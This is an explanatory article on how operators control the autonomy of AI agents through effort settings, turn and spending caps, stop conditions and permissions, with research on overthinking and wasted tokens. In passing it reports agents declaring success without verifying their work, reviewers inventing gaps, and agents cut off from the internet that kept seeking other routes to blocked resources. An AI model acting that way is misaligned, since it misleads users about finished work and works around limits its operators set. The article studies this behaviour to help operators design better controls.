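# Effort settings, tool budgets and stop conditions: how operators control the autonomy of reasoning models in multi-step tasks

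## What decides how long an agent keeps working?

A large language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate thinking, in reasoning tokens, before it answers. It is an agent if it works on a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as programs that read files, run commands or search the web, and reading what they return. Programmers are the heaviest users of agents so far. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the nearly one million tool calls that the AI company Anthropic sampled from its customers' agents in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

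An agent may work for a few seconds or for most of an hour before it returns to the user, whereas a chatbot waits for a new message after each answer. In a study of Claude Code, its programming agent, Anthropic found that the median uninterrupted stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, while in early January 2026 roughly one stretch in a thousand ran past 45 minutes. The model strongly influences how long the agent works, because it can continue or stop at every step. The operator, the person or company that configures the agent, can influence this with instructions and limits. The user, who gives the agent its task and may also be the operator, can interrupt.

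### The agent loop

A language model on its own can only produce text. To run a command, it has to write a request in a set format, and some other piece of software has to carry the request out. That software is the harness. It supplies the tools and, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* puts it, manages the context the model sees. Model and harness take turns in a loop:

1. The harness sends the model a prompt that contains the task, the operator's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any earlier conversation.
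2. The model responds. It may write text, request one or more tool calls, or do both.
3. If the response contains tool calls, the harness runs them, or refuses to, and adds the results to the conversation.
4. The harness sends the longer conversation back to the model, which responds again.
5. Once the model responds without requesting a tool, the loop ends and the harness delivers that last text.

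This is the cycle described in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building the Claude Code loop into other programs. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent. Thinking happens inside step 2. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude models can reflect on each tool result before choosing what to do next, or respond directly without thinking.

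A turn is one round of the loop, in which the model responds, its tools run and the results return to it. A run is the whole sequence from task to final reply. Usage varies, which causes confusion. Bolin, for example, calls the entire run a turn, so one of his turns can contain hundreds of tool calls.

### A short run, turn by turn

The Agent SDK documentation gives a small example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a code file.

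In the first turn, the model requests a run of the project's tests, and the harness returns output showing three failures. The model could have stopped here and described the failures accurately, but that would have been of little use to someone who wanted them fixed. It could also have asked the user whether the tests or the code reflected the intended behaviour, since a failing test can mean that either is wrong.

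In the second turn, the agent reads two files, auth.ts and its test file. It does no other exploration, which is how widely an agent searches or reads before it acts. It could also have read the code that depends on auth.ts, which would have taken longer and might have revealed a reason to fix the bug differently. Or it could have proposed a fix and waited for the user to agree.

In the third turn the model edits auth.ts and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It could also have skipped the second test run and reported success right after the edit. It would have finished sooner, but with no evidence that the edit worked.

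The model then replies, in text alone, that it has fixed the bug and the tests pass. The run ends because this reply contains no tool call. The model could have kept going here too, by writing extra tests or tidying the surrounding code.

Anthropic counts this as four turns, three with tool calls and one final reply. Its optional cap on turns counts only those with tool calls. A cap of two would have ended the run just before the edit, so the operator would have paid for the diagnosis without getting the problem fixed.

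The request does not determine this particular route. Anthropic's general guide to Claude Code describes another plausible route for "fix the failing tests", in which the agent also searches for the relevant source files before reading them. Agents can also ask questions in different ways. In Codex, an agent can ask the user a question by ending its run with one. The Agent SDK includes a tool that lets the agent ask the user a question and then continue the same run.

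### Why the model decides when the run ends

In the basic loop, the harness checks only whether the model's latest response contains a tool call. No separate component judges whether the task is complete. When people say the model "decides" to stop, they mean that, given the conversation so far, it generated a closing message instead of another tool call. By default, the Agent SDK sets no limit on turns or spending, so the run continues as long as the model keeps requesting tools, unless an error or a person stops it.

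Developers can choose how many decisions to leave to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, written for a model from August 2025, describes designs ranging from those in which the model makes nearly all the decisions to those in which ordinary program code controls most of the branching and the model fills in narrow steps. Giving the model more of the decisions lets an agent respond to what it finds, such as a bug that turns out to be in a different file, but it also makes the length of the run depend on the model's judgement of when the work is finished.

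The task affects how good that judgement can be. According to Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code, "Claude stops when the work looks done", and without a check that the agent can run, looking done is the only signal it has. In the test-fixing request, the tests provide that check, and the model has read output showing that the three failing tests now pass. Passing tests don't prove that the code is correct, but they give the agent a definite point at which to stop.

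The contrasting example in the Agent SDK documentation, "Improve this codebase", has no clear stopping point. No output the agent could read would show that the codebase is now improved, and there is always something else to edit. Anthropic describes a related problem with agents that review code. A reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and acting on every finding produces needless layers of code and tests for cases that can't occur. An agent told only to improve things is in much the same position.

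The vagueness can also end a run too early. An agent could make one cosmetic change, which is technically an improvement, and stop. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends explicit success criteria so that the model does not have to judge what is "good enough" and finish early. If the operator supplies no stop condition, meaning a rule for when a run ends, the model in effect sets its own, which is hard for the operator to predict when the task is open-ended. Anthropic therefore calls a budget a good default for agents in production.

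Many runs end before the task is finished. Anthropic's study of Claude Code examined 500,000 completed stretches of work and 500,000 interruptions by users. Claude most often stopped itself to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), obtain missing credentials or access (12%) or get approval before an action (11%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and in 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Claude classified the cases, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that missing information and unsettled choices often end a run.

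### Hard limits and advisory signals

Operators can influence how long an agent runs through advisory signals, which the model takes into account, or hard limits, which are enforced by the harness, the software that runs the model's actions. Hard limits are possible because the model can only request actions, and the harness can refuse a request or stop calling the model.

The effort setting, with values such as low, medium and high, is advisory. Anthropic's *Effort* describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" and says that at low effort a Claude model still thinks about sufficiently difficult problems, but less than at a higher setting. A separate parameter sets a hard limit on the total number of tokens in a response.

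Written instructions are advisory as well, however strict they sound. One sample prompt in OpenAI's guide allows "an absolute maximum of 2 tool calls", but only the model applies this budget. Unless the operator has also programmed the harness to count calls, a third will go through. The same prompt lets the model exceed the limit if it reports its findings and the user confirms.

Advisory text can also be lost during long runs. As a conversation approaches the limit of the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive, so a rule such as "stop after ten searches" in the opening message could be lost partway through the work. Summarizing does not affect a turn cap, because the cap is stored in the harness's settings, outside the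 conversation.

A hard limit such as a turn cap stops an agent at a fixed point, whether it is making no progress or is one edit away from finishing. In the Agent SDK, the run then ends with an error code and no final text, although the operator can resume the session with a higher limit. Refusing a single tool call is less disruptive, because the model receives the refusal as the result of its request and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

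A hard limit also applies only to actions that go through it. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but Bolin points out that the sandbox doesn't cover tools from outside servers, which have to enforce their own guardrails.

### Depth, work and authority

People often speak of giving an agent "more autonomy" as though there were one dial for it. There are at least three separate quantities:

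- **Depth of thought** is how much the model reasons at each step.
- **Total work** is how much the agent does over the whole run: how many turns it takes, how many files it reads, how often it checks its results.
- **Authority** is what the agent may do without a person's approval.

How much an agent thinks and how long it works can be unrelated to how much harm it can do. An agent with permission only to read files cannot damage anything, even if it thinks at length over five turns. If it has permission to run any command, it can do a lot of harm in one turn with very little thinking. Lowering its effort setting would save money but leave its permissions unchanged.

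| Control | Depth of thought | Total work | Authority | What applies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort setting | Yes | Yes | No | Model |
| Written instructions on persistence or exploration | Sometimes | Yes | No, but they affect how often the agent asks | Model |
| Tool-call budget in the prompt | No | Yes | No | Model, unless the harness also counts |
| Turn cap or spending cap | No | Yes | No | Harness |
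| Stop condition | No | Yes | No | Model, or harness if it runs a check |
| Visible plan (intended steps that a person can read) | No | Indirectly | Only if a person must approve it first | Model writes it; harness can block edits until approval |
| Permission rules and approval points | No | Indirectly | Yes | Harness |

The effort setting is the most likely to cause confusion, because it sounds as if it controls only thinking. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, it also affects how many files the agent reads, how much it verifies and how far it gets through a task before checking in. Written instructions can also cause confusion, because they don't override the harness. If an operator tells an agent never to ask for confirmation, the agent may comply, but a harness that requires approval for deleting files will still require it.

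### What persistence costs

Persistence is how long an agent keeps working before it ends the run or hands the task back to a person. The test-fixing example shows why more persistence can help, since the agent didn't turn its diagnosis into a working repair until the third turn. If that first edit had failed, the agent could have used a fourth and fifth turn to read the new error and try again. Harder tasks need more of these retries.

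Data from actual use loosely support the same conclusion. Anthropic reports that among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The models, the product and users' habits may all have changed over those months, so the figures can't show how much of the gain came from letting the agent work longer.

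In Codex, the total number of tokens sent grows faster than the number of turns, because every request includes the whole conversation so far. If each turn adds *k* tokens, the *n*th request carries about *nk* tokens and a run of *n* turns sends about *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 in total, which is 55*k* for ten turns and 5,050*k* for a hundred. Bolin acknowledges this quadratic growth and explains that OpenAI's servers reuse earlier computation for the unchanged part of the prompt. As long as the reuse works, the computation grows roughly linearly with the number of turns. Extra turns may also make the work worse. Anthropic warns that as the context window fills, the model makes more mistakes and loses track of earlier instructions.

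An agent's decisions get harder to check the longer it works. The closing message of the test-fixing run is one sentence long, and it leaves out which files the agent chose not to read and why it changed the code instead of the tests. A user can reconstruct that in a minute when a run takes three turns, but few will try when it takes a hundred. Anthropic sampled tool calls from its customers' agents and found some form of human involvement in 87% of those on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. One explanation it offers is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Some customers may review the results after the agent has acted, but Anthropic can't see those reviews.

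## What does an effort setting change in an agent's behaviour?

An operator sets the effort level with one word in the request to the model, such as "medium" or "high". On Claude models, this setting affects how much work the agent does as well as how much it thinks. Earlier controls of this kind affected only thinking, and operators set them as a number of tokens.

### From fixed budgets to adaptive thinking

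Older Claude models took a parameter called `budget_tokens`, which set an allowance of tokens for thinking. Google's Gemini 2.5 models had a similar parameter, which developers could set from 128 to 32,768 tokens on Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Thinking*, Google's guide for its cloud customers, this budget was a soft limit that the model might overshoot or undershoot.

The operator also has to choose a fixed budget before knowing how hard each step will be. In the test-fixing run, requesting the first test run takes almost no thought, while working out why three tests fail could take a lot. A small budget might cut the diagnosis short, but a large one is unnecessary for the rest of the run.

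Anthropic's replacement is adaptive thinking, which arrived with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, in Fortune (2026). The model decides for each request whether to think and for how long, and it may answer a simple factual question without thinking at all. In an agent's run, it decides again after every tool result. Anthropic considers this a good fit for long runs because the right amount of reasoning varies from step to step.

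AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which also sells access to Claude, says in its guide *Adaptive thinking* that adaptive thinking "reliably drives better performance" than a fixed thinking budget, but gives no figures. Anthropic has withdrawn fixed budgets in stages. Opus 4.5 accepts a budget alongside an effort level, Opus 4.6 accepts one only as a deprecated option, and Opus 4.7 rejects any request that contains one.

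Google switched from numeric thinking budgets to named levels with Gemini 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro already adjusted its thinking to the request when the developer set no budget, so the switch changed less about who decides how much the model thinks.

### Levels and defaults in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI use almost the same effort scale in their November 2026 documentation, where `xhigh` means extra high. Google's scale in its September 2026 documentation is shorter.

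| Model | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low, medium, high | medium |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low, medium, high | high |
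| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | minimal, low, medium, high | minimal |

The OpenAI levels in the table come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, has the same five levels as the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

The scales differ most at their lowest levels. At OpenAI's `none`, introduced with GPT-5.1, the model never generates reasoning tokens but can still call tools, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.1*. Google's `minimal` nearly turns thinking off, but the model may still reason briefly about a complex task. Claude's lowest level is `low`, where Anthropic says the model skips thinking on simple tasks. At `high` it almost always thinks, and at `max` there is no constraint on how deeply it thinks.

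Anthropic and OpenAI are both cautious about the upper effort levels. Anthropic intends `xhigh` for coding and agent tasks that run for more than 30 minutes and use millions of tokens, and reserves `max` on Fable 5.2 for measuring the model's ceiling and for rare tasks where time and cost don't matter. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* recommends `xhigh` only when a developer's own tests show a clear benefit.

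The default effort level changes from one model to the next. GPT-5 defaulted to medium, GPT-5.1 to none and GPT-6.1 Sol to medium again. Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium, so a program that doesn't set an effort level will run one level lower after the upgrade.

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because some users at high were waiting so long that the interface seemed frozen. It restored the old default on April 7, after users said they would rather start with more intelligence and choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff". The episode doesn't isolate the effect of effort, because Anthropic traced the complaints about Claude's performance to three separate issues, only one of which was the lower default.

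### Effects on tool calls and replies

An effort setting can affect an agent's actions because tool calls are also text that the model generates. Anthropic says the setting affects every token in a response, including tool calls and messages to the user, and that it works even when thinking is switched off.

At lower effort levels, Claude tends to make fewer tool calls and to combine several operations into one. It starts work without first explaining what it is about to do and finishes with a short confirmation. At higher levels, it may make more calls, explain its plan first, summarize its changes in detail and write fuller code comments.

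In the test-fixing run, an agent at a low setting might read both files with one command, make the edit and report success without rerunning the tests. At a high setting, it might also read the code that depends on auth.ts.

OpenAI described a similar effect for GPT-5. Its setting controls "how hard the model thinks and how willingly it calls tools", and at a lower level the agent explores less. OpenAI also recommends raising the level to make an agent more persistent and less likely to ask clarifying questions. Anthropic similarly reports that Claude at low effort tends to ask the user for context rather than use tokens to work something out. Lowering effort to save time may therefore make an agent interrupt people more often.

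Not all developers' descriptions go this far. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, from June 2026, defines the setting only as guidance on how much to think, although it recommends the higher levels for longer and more complex agent tasks. Google's guides describe how its levels affect thinking, but not how they affect tool calls. More thinking could well change which tools a Gemini agent chooses, but Google doesn't promise any particular effect.

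Low effort can make an agent more disciplined or less careful, depending on the model and the task. Opus 4.7 follows effort levels more strictly than Opus 4.6 did, especially at low and medium, where it does only what the user asked. This helps a user who wants only the failing tests fixed, because the agent is less likely to tidy the surrounding code. When a task with several parts runs at low effort, Anthropic advises operators to add an explicit checklist. If Opus 4.7 reasons too shallowly about a complex problem, Anthropic recommends raising the effort level before adding instructions to compensate.

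Haiku 5.5, a model for fast, high-volume work, is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, when it runs on long agent prompts at low effort. Any of these lowers the cost of the run but can leave the user with a wrong answer that looks finished. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5, the `minimal` level also sometimes caused runs to end too early.

Anthropic treats such omissions as the main sign that an agent needs more effort. If the agent skipped a file, didn't run the tests or gave up partway through restructuring some code, the operator should try a higher level. If the agent had all the relevant information, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong, switching to a more capable model is the better option.

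Effort affects the length of replies less than the general description suggests. Lowering it doesn't reliably shorten what the user sees on Opus 5, and it barely changes the length on Fable 5.2. Anthropic tells developers to ask for shorter replies in the prompt. OpenAI has offered a separate `verbosity` parameter for this since GPT-5.

### How a model learns what a level means

The model receives the effort level with the prompt. According to Anthropic, the model learned during training how to behave at each level, and the level influences how thorough and certain it needs to be before it considers a task done. The company also watches for overthinking during training, which makes the model less effective.

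Anthropic's account doesn't explain which tasks or rewards produced the behaviour. OpenAI's and Google's guides to their settings don't describe this part of training either.

One method that could produce such levels is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. A developer could define the score for a run as

*R* = *S* − *λT*

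where *S* is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it fails, *T* is the number of tokens it generates, and *λ* is a price per token that the developer sets higher for low effort than for high. An extra check that uses *t* tokens would then raise the expected score only if it raised the probability of success by more than *λt*. At low effort the model would learn to skip checks that rarely catch anything, while at high effort it would learn to keep more of them. This is only an illustration of how a single word could come to affect thinking and actions together, and the developers may use quite different methods.

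### Why a level has no fixed amount

A model that has learned to be more or less thorough will still use different numbers of tokens on different tasks. OpenAI says its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem, and that they adapt to the task's difficulty at every effort level. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes the levels as "relative guidelines" that don't guarantee a number of tokens.

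In Anthropic's example, an agent plans to investigate three possible causes of a bug. If the first check finds the bug, the agent will usually skip the other two, even at high effort. In another Anthropic example, the same prompt produces roughly seven times as many tokens at the higher of two effort levels. That ratio isn't a reliable conversion rate, because on a simple task the two levels might produce almost the same run.

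Claude models have a separate hard limit on each response, `max_tokens`, which counts thinking as well as visible text, so raising effort without raising the limit can cut replies short. OpenAI has an equivalent limit and warns that a response can reach it before any visible text appears, so the operator pays for the reasoning but gets no answer. OpenAI suggests leaving at least 25,000 tokens of room at first. Anthropic points out that each request in an agent's loop has its own `max_tokens`, so the limit doesn't cap the cost of the whole run.

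Effort levels with the same name also differ between models. Anthropic calibrated Sonnet 5.5's levels differently from Sonnet 5's, so "medium" produces different amounts of thinking on the two. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 at medium as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high, and says that Fable 5 at its lower settings often outperforms earlier models at `xhigh`. Comparisons between developers are even less exact because their scales share no common unit. "High" is the top level on Google's scale and the third of five on Anthropic's.

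### Changing effort during a run

An operator might want high effort while the agent diagnoses a problem and low effort for the routine steps that follow. Until recently, changing the level partway through could be expensive because it disrupted the prompt cache, which lets a server reuse its work on the unchanged beginning of a prompt.

In an example from Anthropic, the first request caches the full text of *Pride and Prejudice*, which is 188,086 tokens. A second request reads those tokens from the cache, leaving 21 input tokens for the server to process from scratch.

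Changing the effort level partway through a task may force the server to process some or all of the conversation again. The cache lets the server reuse its work on an earlier request, but only up to the point where the new request differs. Anthropic writes the effort level into the prompt that the model receives, so changing the level changes the prompt. If each turn adds the same number of tokens, the server could have to process about 50 times as many tokens after a change at the fiftieth request as it would if the level had stayed the same.

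In July 2026 Anthropic therefore advised developers to choose one effort level per conversation and keep it. If a step needed more thought, they could add a sentence such as "Please think hard before responding" to the newest message, which leaves the earlier text unchanged. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* likewise recommends that developers add the operator's new standing instructions as messages instead of editing the old ones.

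Newer models allow the effort setting itself to change in this way. Anthropic's per-message effort, available on models including Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, lets the developer set a new level by adding a system message, without invalidating the cache. OpenAI's version for GPT-6 uses a `configuration_update` item, whose level applies until another such item replaces it. The developer has to leave the original setting in the request unchanged, because editing it would alter the beginning of the prompt.

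Adaptive thinking already varies how much the model thinks at each step, so changing the effort setting is probably most useful when the operator has information that the model lacks, for instance that a quick answer matters more than a thorough one for the next few messages.

### Running an effort sweep

Since a level on one model says little about the same level on another, Anthropic advises developers to run an effort sweep whenever they change models. A sweep is an experiment in which the same agent attempts the same tasks at several levels. Anthropic leaves the details to the developer, but a reasonable procedure would be:

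1. Collect tasks that represent the agent's actual work, including hard ones, and decide how to judge whether each is complete.
2. Run them all at the model's default level and at the levels on either side, with the same instructions, tools and limits. Repeat each task several times, because an agent can take a different route on each attempt.
3. Set `max_tokens` high enough for the highest level. Otherwise truncated responses could make high effort look worse than it is.
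4. Record the success rate, tokens, time and number of tool calls, along with how often the agent stopped early, skipped a check or asked a question.
5. Choose the lowest level at which quality holds, and try `xhigh` or `max` only if the results are still not good enough.

OpenAI's slightly different advice to developers moving to GPT-6 is to keep their current effort level if the new model supports it. This is a convenient starting point, but it doesn't show whether a lower level on the new model would work just as well.

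A higher effort level can cost more per run but less per completed task. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks at each level. At low effort, each run costs 10 cents and 60 succeed, or about 16.7 cents per success. At medium effort, each run costs 14 cents and 90 succeed, or about 15.6 cents per success. Medium effort is slightly cheaper per success in this invented case, even before counting the time someone spends finding and repairing the 40 failures at low effort.

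A sweep can also show that changing the model would help more than raising the effort setting. Anthropic suggests that anyone considering Haiku 5.5 at `xhigh` or `max` compare it with Sonnet 5.5 on performance, cost and speed, since a more capable model may do the same work better at a lower effort setting.

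## When does more effort pay off?

A developer who raises the effort setting pays more for every run, including runs that would have succeeded anyway. Whether the increase is worthwhile depends on how much the success rate rises for each extra token or dollar. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 range from large gains to none. They differ partly because some tasks left more room for improvement, and partly because some agents used the extra effort to look up the answer.

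### Overthinking in early reasoning models

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) gave an early reason to doubt that more thinking always helps agents. They define overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use outside feedback, such as the output of a test. They ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of test tasks made from real issues in software projects. They report analysing 4,018 runs in the abstract but 3,908 in the results section.

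The researchers looked for three kinds of behaviour. In "analysis paralysis", an agent keeps planning but makes little progress. In "rogue actions", it requests several dependent steps at once without waiting for the first result. In "premature disengagement", it ends the run based on an unchecked prediction that its fix works or that the task is impossible.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each run and scored it from 0 to 10, without seeing whether the agent had solved the issue. Four experts also scored 20 runs, and their scores correlated strongly with the model's. The scale measures contact with the environment, not efficiency. Under the scoring instructions, an agent that applies the same failing fix three times gets a 0 because it waits for the result each time, while an agent that announces a fix and quits without applying it gets a 10.

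Models with higher overthinking scores solved fewer issues. Among reasoning models, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 7.9 percentage points lower. This correlation doesn't show that overthinking caused the failures. A weak model might misunderstand what its tools return, then rely on its own reasoning instead and fail the task. Cuadron and colleagues suggest something similar for small models, which had higher scores. Part of the correlation also comes from the scale itself, since quitting without applying a fix raises an agent's score and usually means it has failed.

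The scores were still useful for choosing between attempts. With o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, one pass through the tasks at low effort solved 21.0% for $400, while one at high effort solved 29.1% for $1,400. The researchers then ran low effort twice and kept whichever attempt had the lower overthinking score. This solved 27.3% for $800, 43% less than the high-effort pass cost. A third attempt raised the success rate to 30.3% and the total cost to $1,200.

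High effort cost about $123 for each percentage point gained over a single low-effort pass. The second low-effort attempt cost about $63 per point gained and the third about $133, so repeated attempts had diminishing returns too. These prices seem to leave out the judge, because the $800 listed for two low-effort attempts is exactly twice the price of one.

High effort is also distinct from overthinking, since o1's average overthinking score was slightly lower at high effort (2.4) than at low effort (2.8). This may be because a model that thinks too little is more likely to quit without checking. Changing the interface helped more than changing the effort setting. When o1 at high effort could request tools through a built-in format instead of ordinary text, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format explains the whole gain, because it helped much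 less on another benchmark.

### What counts as waste

An expensive run isn't necessarily wasteful, since the task may need all of the work. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, therefore try to measure waste separately from cost. They count text as waste if someone could remove it without losing any useful work. They describe four patterns:

- **Restatement:** the agent repeats something already in the conversation, such as a policy or its own plan.
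- **Duplicate fetching:** it calls a tool again for information that it already has and that hasn't changed.
- **Padding:** it writes text that doesn't advance the task, such as a long preamble or sign-off.
- **Detours:** it tries something reasonable that turns out to be unnecessary, such as an approach it later abandons.

The first three are "strict waste", which the agent could have avoided at the time. A detour is unnecessary only in hindsight.

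A language model judge reads the complete run, without being told whether the agent succeeded, and quotes every passage that could be cut. Suppose an airline's instructions say that basic economy tickets are not refundable. An agent that copies out this rule is restating it. If the agent concludes that a particular booking is basic economy and therefore not refundable, the judge should keep that sentence, because it applies the rule to a fact and draws a new conclusion.

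Zeng and colleagues applied this method to six models on benchmarks for software engineering, customer service and general tool use. The judge marked roughly 18% of the output tokens as waste. On more than 45% of the tasks, one agent wasted more tokens than another produced in total to solve the same task. Models that wasted less were not consistently less successful, and the share of waste differed more between benchmarks than between models.

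### Deleting the marked text

If the marked text is waste, deleting it should make little difference. Zeng and colleagues tested this with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose reasoning is fully visible, on SWE-bench Verified and MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents use many unfamiliar tools.

In the first test, the researchers stopped a run partway through, deleted the strict waste up to that point and let the agent continue. On SWE-bench Verified, doing this a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through did not change the success rate. On MCP-Atlas, deletions after the second or third turn also did no harm, but deletions after the first turn lowered the success rate from 75.3% to 65.6%. Nine tasks went from solved to unsolved, and none went the other way. Text that repeats the request may help an agent get started, even though it contains no new information.

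The second test compared the agent's next actions in 16 continuations generated from the original conversation and 16 from the shortened one. After the researchers deleted marked waste, the actions changed significantly in 3.0% of turns on SWE-bench Verified and 10.5% on MCP-Atlas. The threshold for significance was 5%, so chance alone could account for the 3.0% but probably not the 10.5%. Deleting all earlier reasoning changed the actions significantly in 25.0% of turns on SWE-bench Verified and 37.9% on MCP-Atlas.

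In the third test, each time the model finished thinking, a judge removed restatement and padding from its reasoning, and the model chose its action based on what remained.

| Reasoning deleted during the run | Solved, SWE-bench Verified | Solved, MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Restatement and padding (41% and 46% of reasoning) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

Kimi K3 evidently needs some of its reasoning, but could do almost as well with just over half of it. Having a judge delete the rest doesn't save money by itself, because the model has already generated that text. To save money, a developer would have to train the model not to write it.

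### The price of each step up

Zeng and colleagues also ran Kimi K3 on the same tasks at four effort levels: none, low, high and max. The token counts below are totals for all tasks.

| Change in effort | Extra output tokens | Success rate | Tokens per percentage point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None to low | −1.48 million | Slight gain | Negative: better results for fewer tokens |
| Low to high | +0.99 million | 69.7% to 78.4% | About 114,000 |
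| High to max | +0.80 million | No measurable gain | No finite price |

The figure of about 114,000 tokens per point comes from dividing 990,000 tokens by the gain of 8.7 points. No such figure can be calculated for the step to max, which used another 800,000 tokens without a measurable gain. The average from low to max is about 206,000 tokens per point, which looks moderately worse but hides the lack of improvement in the last step.

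Going from none to low effort adds reasoning tokens but still produces a saving, because the agent writes less in its replies and tool calls. With reasoning off, it wrote about 12 times as much there as at low effort, both on SWE-bench Verified and on a set of retail customer-service tasks. Some of the thinking apparently moved into the visible text, where the agent spent more of its output interpreting tool results.

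In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models. On tasks it solved at every effort level, Luna averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Turning reasoning off made these tasks 4.58 times as expensive.

Counting only output tokens also underestimates the cost of higher effort, because each extra turn resends the whole conversation to the model. On software tasks that it solved at every effort level, GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model in the same family, cost an average of $0.27 per task at low effort and $1.24 at `xhigh`. Model calls nearly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4, and input tokens accounted for $0.43 of the $0.97 increase.

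### Why useful work may change nothing

At max effort, Kimi K3 generated 6.6 times as many reasoning tokens per run as at low, yet the judge rated 66% of this reasoning as useful. This is compatible with the lack of improvement from high to max, because the judge was scoring whether a passage contributed to the run it appears in, while the marginal return depends on whether a run at lower effort would have succeeded without it.

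Suppose the agent that fixes auth.ts also reads the code that depends on the file, finds no conflict and reruns the tests. The judge would probably keep these steps, since they gather new information and the test results might have been different. But if the first edit was already correct, a shorter run would have ended with the same fix.

When Kimi K3's effort setting was raised from low to high, 69% of the additional tokens went to tasks whose outcome didn't change and 27% to failures that became successes. From high to max, the shares were 81% and 12%. On tasks solved at both high and max, max cost 1.62 times as much, but the share of waste barely moved, from 23.7% to 24.9%, so the agent was mostly taking a longer route to the same result.

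On SWE-bench Verified, higher effort led the agent to take more turns, and the largest increase in its reasoning was in checking results. In customer service, the agent took about the same number of turns and roughly the same actions, but reasoned more between them.

Other researchers also found more checking without better results. Sun and colleagues tested eight models on software tasks, each at its lowest and highest reasoning levels. All eight checked their work more at the highest level, whether they passed a task at both levels or failed it at both. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) reports a separate benchmark in which runs with the most rechecking of settled facts cost about 18 times as much as runs with none and were no more successful.

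Zeng and colleagues advise against having the harness cut long reasoning short, because on most benchmarks the share of waste in Kimi K3's reasoning was highest early in the run. A cutoff would remove the later, less wasteful part.

### The harness changes the bill

The same model at the same effort level can do very different amounts of reasoning depending on the harness. When Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi K3 on the same tasks in five harnesses at one effort level, the agent produced more than four times as much reasoning in one harness as in another.

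Some of the waste came from software faults that raising or lowering effort would not fix. Three of the harnesses (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Kimi Code CLI) started the SWE-bench tasks in the wrong Python environment, so programs failed to load and the agents kept retrying. Kimi Code CLI also offered the model a timeout value that the harness itself then rejected.

The harness also affects how much an operator can save by lowering effort. Weinberger and Hozez of PointFive tested the same method of controlling effort with Claude Sonnet 5 in two harnesses. It cut the cost per run by about 75% in DeepSeek Harness and by about 19% in Claude Code. DeepSeek Harness requested heavy reasoning by default on every call, so there was more to cut. In DeepSeek Harness, all 15 runs with reduced effort and all 15 without the reduction succeeded, so the tasks were too easy to show how lower effort might affect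 results on harder ones.

Zeng and colleagues also removed the agents' internet access. The agents often kept trying to install software or looked for other ways to reach the unavailable resources. They wrote substantially more, yet their measured share of waste fell. The judge treated many of the retries as reasonable attempts, although the task had become practically impossible. A long run can therefore have a low waste ratio even when it has almost no chance of success. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the harness should detect such a constraint, tell the model about it and end the run if further progress is unlikely.

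### How far the Kimi K3 results reach

The effort experiment covers only Kimi K3 because it was the only one of the six models that exposed its full reasoning. Developers train their effort levels in different ways, so another model might stop improving at a lower level or keep improving up to the highest.

The removal tests support the judge's decisions about strict waste, but they did not delete detours, which the judge also counted as waste. Detours made up most of the waste in almost all the models, and they are the hardest category to judge. An abandoned approach can easily look unnecessary in a finished run, but the agent had to try it to find out. The 18% figure is therefore better read as an estimate of what an agent with hindsight could have left out than as what an operator could cut today.

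The benchmarks also have known answers, and an automatic test decides whether the agent succeeded, so an additional check has value in the results only if it changes the verdict. In ordinary use, the user doesn't have an answer key, so evidence that a fix works can be valuable even if the fix was already correct.

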